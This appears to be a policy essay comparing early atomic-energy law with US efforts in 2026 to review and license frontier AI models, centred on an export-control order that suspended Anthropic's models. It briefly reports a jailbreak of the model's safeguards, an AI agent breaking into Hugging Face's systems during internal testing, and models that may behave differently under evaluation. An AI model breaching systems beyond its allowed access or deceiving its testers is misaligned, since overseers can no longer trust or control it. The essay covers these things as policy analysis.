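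### Whether discretion could be taken back

Groves considered "broad discretionary powers" essential to the new commission. Attlee said that nobody yet knew enough to write a detailed or permanent scheme, and Wilmot gave the same reason for the bill's brevity. Palmer was willing to trust Wilmot with such powers but feared that another minister might use them to stifle research.

Officials with discretion can also do too little. The British government was asking for powers to meet an urgent danger, but Harold Davies, a Labour member, noted that its bill allowed the Minister to control atomic energy without obliging him to control anything. Law, who supported the bill, conceded that Parliament could lead the horse to water but could not make it drink.

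The scientists who warned in 1945 that broad powers would escape review also had reason to fear that those powers would last. Congress opened reactors to private owners after eight years and ended government ownership of fuel after eighteen, but its definition of restricted data is still law after eighty years. Companies that expected to profit lobbied for private reactors, while researchers who wanted more open data probably had much less influence.

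Uncertainty is a good reason to make rules easy to change, but not to go without them. Officials can publish a standard based on the best available guess and correct it when they learn more.

### How the choices came apart

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA show that governments do not have to make these four choices together.

| Choice | Main arguments for it | Main arguments against it | NIH in 1976 |
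|---|---|---|---|
| Acting early | The danger cannot wait; experts will leave; a treaty needs national control | Other states may take alarm | Yes |
| Putting power in one body | The danger outweighs the cost; one authority can move fast | Useful applications may never appear | Only partly: NIH wrote the rules, local committees helped to apply them, and companies were exempt |
| Imposing secrecy | It protects a lead; a leak cannot be undone | It gains little time, slows science and feeds suspicion | No |
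| Granting discretion without standards | Nobody knows enough to write rules | Powers are hard to take back, and officials may not use them | No: NIH set containment levels and promised to review them every year |

The DNA rules show that a government can act early on a guess about the danger without owning the technology or silencing the people who work on it. But NIH could manage without secrecy partly because people feared an accident, and publishing safety methods helps other laboratories avoid one. A published bomb design helps anyone who wants a bomb, so the DNA rules do not show that Congress could safely have published everything about atomic weapons.

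### What one case can prove

A single case can disprove a general claim. The Soviet test disproved the claim that secrecy and industrial strength would protect the American monopoly for 15 or 20 years. The NIH guidelines showed that early control does not require secrecy, though perhaps no one still claimed that it did.

It is much harder to credit or blame a regime for what followed. No private person built an atomic bomb in the United States after 1946, but nobody could have done so without plants that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The early DNA experiments caused no epidemic, but the bacterium that most researchers used probably could never have caused one. The Soviet bomb shows only that the Atomic Energy Act could not do what some of its supporters had hoped, not that it failed as a domestic law, because Congress could not regulate Soviet factories. Congress also made all four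 choices in one statute as the wartime alliance was breaking up, so historians cannot cleanly separate the effect of each.

Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, argues that comparing two cases can be useful even when they differ, because the differences may show that a policy from one would not work in the other. Four circumstances matter most for the arguments of 1945 and 1946. The government already held the dangerous material, it had produced most of the secret knowledge, the plants were too large and expensive for private builders, and commercial use was years away. Where private companies already own the technology and are selling it, a government has more reason to act quickly than Truman had, but a monopoly would cost far more.

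## Export controls used as a substitute for a licensing law

No American statute requires a licence to build or release an AI model. But on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter under export law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how out of foreign hands. Within hours, Anthropic had withdrawn its two most capable models from all customers worldwide.

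In 1947 the AEC relied on the same department's export controls to monitor sales of reactor equipment while its own rules were unfinished. It needed the controls only temporarily, because Congress had already told it to license that equipment. In 2026 there was no licensing statute for AI, and no rules were being prepared.

### How export law can do the work of a licence

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technical knowledge need a licence to leave the country. Its control list has more than 3,000 items, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey by the Institute for Law and AI. Some items need a licence for nearly every destination, others only for certain countries.

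A company may need an export licence even if it sends nothing abroad. If it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. For example, if a Californian firm would need a licence to send a chip design to India, it also needs one before an Indian engineer on a temporary visa can see the drawings. The rule does not apply to permanent residents. It lets officials decide who may work on a technology inside the country, much as FBI clearances did after 1946.

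BIS can also control an item that is not on the list by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for a particular export because somebody might use the item for a forbidden purpose, such as making weapons. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS does not publish it or ask for comments first. In August 2022 BIS used one to require the chipmaker Nvidia to get a licence before selling certain chips to China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* explains that these letters usually concern particular buyers and often come before a public rule.

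Officials can use these tools to require a named company to get permission before it does something, and they need not publish their reasons. But they generally cannot control software that its makers have already published without restriction, and they cannot control what Americans do with a technology within the United States, whereas a licensing law could cover both.

### Encryption and the Bernstein case

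For much of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, and the State Department licensed its export under the same rules as weapons. Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it, and a key with more bits is harder to guess. American companies could easily sell abroad only products with short keys, typically of 40 bits. In 1995 a French student broke such a key in about eight days, using idle time on ordinary computers.

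Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. The next year Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code, the form of software that programmers write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. She then ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it is published. President Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list, and Patel ruled against the new rules too.

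In May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with her by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. The full appeals court then decided to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. Before it ruled, the government loosened the rules in January 2000. Companies could sell products with encryption keys of any length to most foreign customers after a single technical review, and programmers could post their source code online if they notified the government.

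LawAI's claim that courts struck down the encryption rules as unconstitutional is right about the trial court in *Bernstein*, but the only appeal ruling to that effect never became binding precedent. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, but left open whether the rules were valid. Software companies probably did as much as the *Bernstein* case to change the policy, having complained for years that customers abroad were buying stronger products from foreign suppliers.

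Even when the rules were strictest, a company could usually tell in advance whether its product would be hard to export by checking the length of the encryption key.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model would be a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide which models had crossed it.

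Developers could volunteer to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would help choose those partners. Trump gave the agencies 60 days to write the details. He also said that nothing in this section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The disclaimer applied only to the section on frontier models. Elsewhere in the order, Trump preserved agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could use export law against a model ten days later without breaching the order. This would have surprised a company that had taken the disclaimer as a promise.

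The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other weaknesses. Because the scheme was voluntary, the government might never see some important models, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks in the ones it did see.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

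Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

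A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). A law firm's account on Mondaq says the company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way of checking its users' nationality in that time, so it closed both models to everyone, including Americans.

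On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again without a licence. The exemption also covered foreign staff at those organisations and at Anthropic, Tech Policy Press reported. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The controls lasted 18 days and the public shutdown 19, so commentators give both figures.

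### The security case

Sacks said the jailbreak had made a "cyber weapon" operable, and presented the export order as a reluctant last resort against a company that put its product before safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who gave Axios a more practical reason. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. If Fable really gave attackers something new, even a short delay could have given defenders valuable time to repair their systems.

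Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did such assessments. The department has not published an assessment of Fable. In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Christakis wrote that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern or might be disproportionate, but rejected the idea that it was aimed at Europe.

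Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, that it would comply with the directive but disagreed with it. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that a demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws, all already known. It also said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any company, and that a rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

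In its fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic also conceded that Amazon's technique had once led Fable to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including several older and weaker ones of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had examined the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

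If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order denied attackers only what they could get elsewhere. The tests do not fully settle the matter, because officials may have feared what the same technique could extract with more effort, and repeating Amazon's examples cannot rule that out. Anthropic did train a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the filter also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. The government may count the filter as a gain, but it is a small one if the technique was as harmless as Anthropic says.

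The government's dispute with Anthropic also made its motives hard to judge. In February and March 2026 Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on how the military could use its models. They told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This doesn't prove retaliation, but the government could have answered that charge much more easily if it had published criteria.

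Some critics objected to the control itself, not just to how the government imposed it. R Street, a free-market think tank, quoted a researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the prompts were ordinary questions a defender would ask. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warned that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, even inferior ones. Encryption exporters had made the same argument in the 1990s, and the government eventually accepted much of it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argued that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that governments can regulate it at home without stifling competition.

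### A request to OpenAI

While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. That may depend on what counts as such a request, since an official had said the administration tried to get Anthropic to pause its release.

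OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The company expected co-operation to be the quickest way to a general release. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the government cleared the general release within two weeks and that OpenAI set it for 9 July.

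Nobody had ordered OpenAI to do any of this. But when Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler at the July hearing what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decides who may see a model early and when the public may have it, under a scheme that is voluntary in name only. One order and one request are little evidence of a system, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Kessler's answer still supports Conner, because Kessler held the power and described it as the reason to co-operate.

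### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework Trump had asked for but would not publish it. The executive order classified the test and the threshold but not the framework. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

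Companies saw the text at meetings but could not scan or photograph it, so they had to work from memory. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its contents from people who had been briefed. The text covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either. One source in a later Axios *Scoop* (2026) summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Officials wanted to see models close to their final form. During the review, developers would keep the model in a secure environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

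The framework left out open models, which anyone can download and run, and reportedly said that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Export law's exception for published software also covers many of these models. An open model with Fable's abilities could therefore escape both the review and the export controls behind it, even though nobody could recall the model once people had downloaded it.

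Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller developers had complained about being left out. Developers that have not seen the framework cannot know whether their next model will need review, which makes it harder for them to plan than for competitors that have seen it. The government also published no criteria for choosing its trusted partners, which numbered about 100 by August, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026).

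De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civil and military uses. She objects that export law has traditionally published its thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for chips, while keeping the assessment methods secret. The government could do the same for AI. But a threshold for AI would be cruder than a key length, because the usual candidate is the amount of computing used to train a model, and developers can improve a model after training without crossing the threshold. De Mooy treats a published number as a way to choose which models to test for dangerous abilities.

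Congress had faced a similar problem with the AEC, whose opinion decided whether a licence would harm security. But the Atomic Energy Act at least specified which materials and activities needed a licence, whereas in 2026 the companies left out of the talks did not know what needed one.

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

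The administration has also sought promises about how companies police themselves. At the end of September six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Unlike the framework, these promises have public deadlines, but the accord gives the government no new power to enforce them.

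### Review before release, but by statute

Many critics of the June order wanted the government to have a similar power. Anthropic itself said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer's article argued that companies should not decide alone what risks society bears, but called the June version of licensing the worst available, because it was arbitrary and came after the model was on sale. Customers who had built their work around Fable lost access to it overnight.

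Rasser argues that the lack of an institution makes political capture more likely. In June the government acted on one company's report about another company's product, and no independent party had visibly checked the report. He wants Congress to create a review body and a narrow emergency power, both with deadlines and written findings. His argument does not depend on whether the government was right about Fable.

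The government can reply that a statute takes time and a dangerous model may appear before Congress acts. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he also expected the government to write more rules on releases. The need for speed is a fair reason for a temporary order, but it does not explain why the government kept its criteria secret for months after lifting the order, when any emergency had passed.

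### How far the existing powers reach

In 2024 LawAI concluded that the government could not run a full licensing scheme for AI under existing law, though it could use several laws to run part of one.

| Law | What the government could do with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Require a licence before foreigners receive a model or technical knowledge about it | May not cover remote use; generally exempts published software |
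| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings with foreign customers, or make them depend on safety tests | Needs a declared emergency with a foreign source; exempts "informational materials" |
| Defense Production Act | Demand reports on models; direct scarce chips to approved firms; shield safety agreements between companies from antitrust suits | Mostly a law for increasing production; its power to allocate materials has lain unused since the Cold War |
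| Rules on federal contracts and grants | Require testing from suppliers and grantees | Companies can refuse the money |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and settle for audits or deletion of a model | Works case by case; the commission has little experience of security threats |

President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety tests, starting in January 2024. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. Congress had last renewed the act only until September 2025, but in August 2026 De Mooy still treated it as something the government could invoke to force companies to co-operate.

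Export law was the most convenient choice in June, but it fitted the case badly. Legal scholars distinguish three things the government might have wanted to control. One is the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which anybody with enough computing power could use to run a copy. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export law, since a foreign employee who handles them receives the technology itself. But Fable's weights stay on the servers, so customers never receive them.

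The second possibility is that the model's answers are the export. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer explaining how to build a hacking tool might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick named the models but no particular answers, and did not say which controlled items they would help make.

Lutnick restricted access to the model, which lets a customer type a question and read the reply. According to the Harvard essay, this is hard to call a release of the model. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could answer that a rival can question a model millions of times and train its own on the replies, a method called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the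 form of software that computers run, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law went that far.

The two authorities that Lutnick cited caused further trouble. One was a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but he had restricted foreigners of every nationality. The other lets the government control emerging technologies temporarily. On 18 June, four members of the House asked in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice that this second provision requires, and whether other models had the same ability. Kessler later said that BIS had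 held no review with other agencies and had not needed one for an "is informed" letter. That is the usual practice for such letters, but it leaves open the members' question of whether it is enough when the letter relies on a provision with its own procedure.

The government could have used its emergency economic powers instead, but a ban on people reading a model's replies would probably conflict with the exemption for informational materials. The Supreme Court had also struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that challenged the June order in court, invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorise any executive decision of great economic or political importance. Rasser considers the doctrine central to the tariff ruling.

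The First Amendment is harder to apply. Bernstein won on source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. LawAI thinks the government may have a stronger case for restricting weights, which tell a computer what to do and can't be read by humans. But Fable's users lost written answers, not weights. Written answers look more like speech, although no court has decided whether the First Amendment protects an AI model's output as the company's speech or through the user's right to receive information.

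No court ruled on the June order. Legion, an American firm whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute gave the government authority to issue the order. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records. The government's withdrawal from the *Progressive* case in 1979 likewise left the born secret rule untested on appeal. A short order is hard to challenge because the government can withdraw it before any judge decides.

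Congress had also made export decisions unusually hard to challenge in court. It exempted the 2018 Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the right to have a court set aside an arbitrary decision. That right had applied to the AEC's decisions from the start. A company challenging an export order has to show that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the statute, and cannot win by showing that the department's reasons were poor.

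Anthropic did better against the supply chain label, which rested on different laws. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label, though Fortune (2026) reported that a narrower case about another Pentagon rule was still pending in a Washington appeals court at the end of August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's evidence as "slim." Lin could examine that evidence because the government had to produce it, whereas nobody has had to produce the evidence about Fable.

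Export law also substitutes for a licence only by accident. Lutnick's order cut off Americans' access to Fable because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreigners quickly enough. The company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' nationality, according to Mondaq. Once a company can identify its foreign customers, a similar order would block a Canadian hospital from using the model but not a criminal in Ohio.

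## Designing an AI licensing law

Congress could pass a law that gives the government the power it drew from export law in June 2026 and settles in advance the questions the June order left open. Members of both parties, an AI company and several outside experts have proposed such laws, but Congress has passed none. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a useful checklist for these proposals, though a weaker model because its drafters designed it to control a metal. They had to decide what needed a licence, when the Atomic Energy Commission could refuse one, who would oversee the commission and what would happen if a treaty followed.

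### What a licence can hold on to

The AEC could enforce its licences because the government owned all the fissionable material, and nobody could make more without enormous plants. Private companies own today's frontier models, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) concludes that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium. It adds that a state either has the bomb or does not, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. This makes a licence harder to draft, because no natural line separates dangerous models from safe ones in the way that physics separates isotopes that can sustain a chain reaction from those that cannot.

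The usual reply is that advanced chips are scarce. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn accept that chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, but point to large-scale smuggling into China, Chinese firms' incentive to build their own, and better algorithms that get more from each chip. The US government has not restricted exports consistently either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then.

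Chips in 2026 look somewhat like uranium in 1945, when Britain and the United States had gained control of the known supply and the Soviet Union was about to find its own. Controlling chips can slow the training of new models for some years, but it cannot retrieve model weights that people have already copied.

A national licence binds only some developers. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put Chinese AI seven to eight months behind the American frontier. The gap may since have narrowed. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants one set of tests for every frontier model sold in the United States, whatever its country of origin. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points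 out that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to them.

A licence can give defenders time. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, it let companies such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. A licensing agency could require developers to give defenders the same early access to any model with dangerous hacking abilities. Defenders would have to finish the repairs before anyone could download a comparable model. At the current gap between leading and downloadable models, they would have a few months, and the licensing review would use up part of that time. If every American release waited 60 days, a three-month American lead in publicly available models would shrink to about one month, though Chinese developers who train on American models' answers would have to wait too.

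Some commentators think the nuclear comparison supports licensing AI. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) credits the 1954 Atomic Energy Act with letting private industry grow under one clear federal regulator. The Act is the better precedent because it opened the field to private owners. But the government continued to own every reactor's fuel for another ten years, and no AI regulator would have comparable control.

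Government ownership of AI companies is a remote prospect. Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, argues against nationalising them. Foreign nationals make up as much as half of their research staff, and a government project might not be able to employ them. Taxpayers would also have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres. Congress faced neither problem in 1946, when the Army already owned the atomic plants and had hired the scientists.

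### What triggers the licence

The simplest trigger for requiring a license is the computing power used to train a system. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a US Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A company can calculate before training starts whether it will exceed that threshold. The threshold will become outdated as developers learn to build more capable systems with the same computing power. The Secretary of Energy, who would run the scheme, could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, whereas the AEC could add a substance to its list without a vote in Congress.

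Other drafters set thresholds in dollars. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system if training it cost more than $100 million at cloud prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Read literally, the revenue test excludes new models, which people know least about. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill that covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Because these tests apply to the developer's finances, they can cover a new model, but they exempt a small company that adapts someone else's powerful one.

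An AI system's tested capabilities are the closest measure of its danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would have federal agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. The framework borrows from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The biosafety comparison is loose, because those levels are guidance that binds laboratories mostly through their funding, although federal law requires laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens to register.

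The NIH rules of 1976 show how a hazard scale can work even when it is based on guesses about the hazards. NIH had an easier task in one respect, because a biologist could look up the source of the DNA before starting an experiment. An AI developer learns what a model can do only by testing it after training, and a capable model may behave differently during testing. Hawley and Blumenthal address this by including deception of operators among the incidents their programme would test for.

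The remaining possible trigger is an official's opinion, which was used in June. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", and he meant the administration as well as the companies. A sensible statute would use computing power to decide which models the government tests, and the test results to decide which need a licence. The first step is the kind of public screening that De Mooy recommends.

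### Training, internal use or release

Most of the proposals concentrate on the release of AI models, an approach that would have missed the incident that prompted several of them. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test that used a model OpenAI had not released. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the bill would probably not have covered it, because it applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

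OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It trains frontier models without live internet access because it considers current safeguards too weak to allow it. A statute could make these steps legal requirements. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that government can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

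Licensing a training run is difficult because the regulator would have to judge a model that does not yet exist. But it could judge the plan, the security of the building and the means of stopping the run, much as the AEC judged a reactor before construction. Justice Douglas's warning in the Detroit case about money already spent applies with more force to a licence required only at release, when the developer has already paid for everything.

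Resident examiners would avoid the need to choose a single stage at which to require a licence. Under the November framework, a team of federal examiners would work inside each leading company, with full access to its models and facilities, and check the safeguards while staff were building the model. Bank supervisors work this way, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power stations since the late 1970s. The framework does not specify what happens if an examiner finds the safeguards too weak and the company disagrees. It provides for liability, but mainly for defence contractors that conceal risks. Examiners would need the power to refuse or suspend a licence, and Congress would have to define that power.

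China's interim measures, in force since August 2023, apply to generative AI services offered to the Chinese public. A company whose service can shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices treat the filing as permission to launch. They examine the training data, the safeguards and the model's answers to test questions. The technical standard lists 31 risks, most of them about content, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". The measures exempt research that a company does not offer to the public and do little about weights that a Chinese company posts for the rest of the world to download.

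### Grounds for refusal

The AEC could refuse a licence that in its own opinion would be "inimical to the common defense and security". The Hawley–Blumenthal bill errs in the other direction by giving no ground for refusal. A developer must take part in the testing programme and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. It may not release a system until it has done so, and the fine for breaking either rule is at least $1 million a day. But the Secretary of Energy can only report the test results to the developer, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model that failed every test.

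Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have meant this as a first stage. The secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including any licensing requirements that the test results supported. The scientists of 1945 might also have preferred gathering evidence before granting powers, but this order leaves the government unable to stop anything in the meantime.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic's draft is much more exact and would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.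 The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer.

Numerical grounds for refusal are easier to argue about in court, but these numbers measure something nobody can observe in advance. A model seldom causes a disaster alone. It makes an attack easier for someone who might have managed without it, and the official has to estimate how much easier. Congress would need to say whether the official should compare the model with what attackers can already download, which was central to Anthropic's defence in June. Allowing the comparison makes each weak release a justification for the next, but if the law forbids it, the agency will hold back models while equivalents circulate freely. A workable rule might allow the comparison only with models that the government can no longer withdraw.

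### Deadlines and appeals

Two of the recent proposals set strict deadlines for government review, whereas Congress set none for the AEC to decide whether a physicist could publish. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, requires developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial change. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

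Rasser proposes a 30-day pre-release review by a new agency, with written findings checked by an independent party. For an acute threat, the agency could finish an emergency review in 72 hours and then order temporary measures. It would have to justify them in writing within 30 days, or the order would lapse. He puts the burden of proof on the government throughout.

What happens when the agency misses a review deadline matters more than how long the deadline is. If models are then approved by default, an agency without enough experts will let dangerous ones through, whereas refusal by default will hold up harmless models and give officials little reason to hurry. Rasser wants to build his agency on CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Ball wrote in June that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos. Approval by default probably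 suits routine reviews until the agency has shown that it can finish on time, provided that it keeps a separate emergency power.

The right of appeal depends on who makes the first decision. Under Anthropic's draft, a federal judge in Washington would decide whether to halt a model, and only the Commerce Department could request it. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a similar role for the courts in September, along with government auditors and a duty on companies to take reasonable care. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill includes no right of appeal, so a developer would have to rely on general administrative procedure law, and the bill sets so few standards that a judge would have little to apply.

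### Supervision, expiry and treaties

Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, the AEC's successor, which has secure laboratories and experience testing dangerous things in secret. It also develops AI for its own research, so it would face a milder form of the AEC's conflict between promoting and regulating a technology. The NSA has a different conflict, because it breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones. If it reviewed every model with new hacking abilities, it might want to use those abilities itself, and it might be slow to tell defenders about flaws that a model finds. The AEC had a similar conflict when it licensed the uranium trade while being the trade's main customer.

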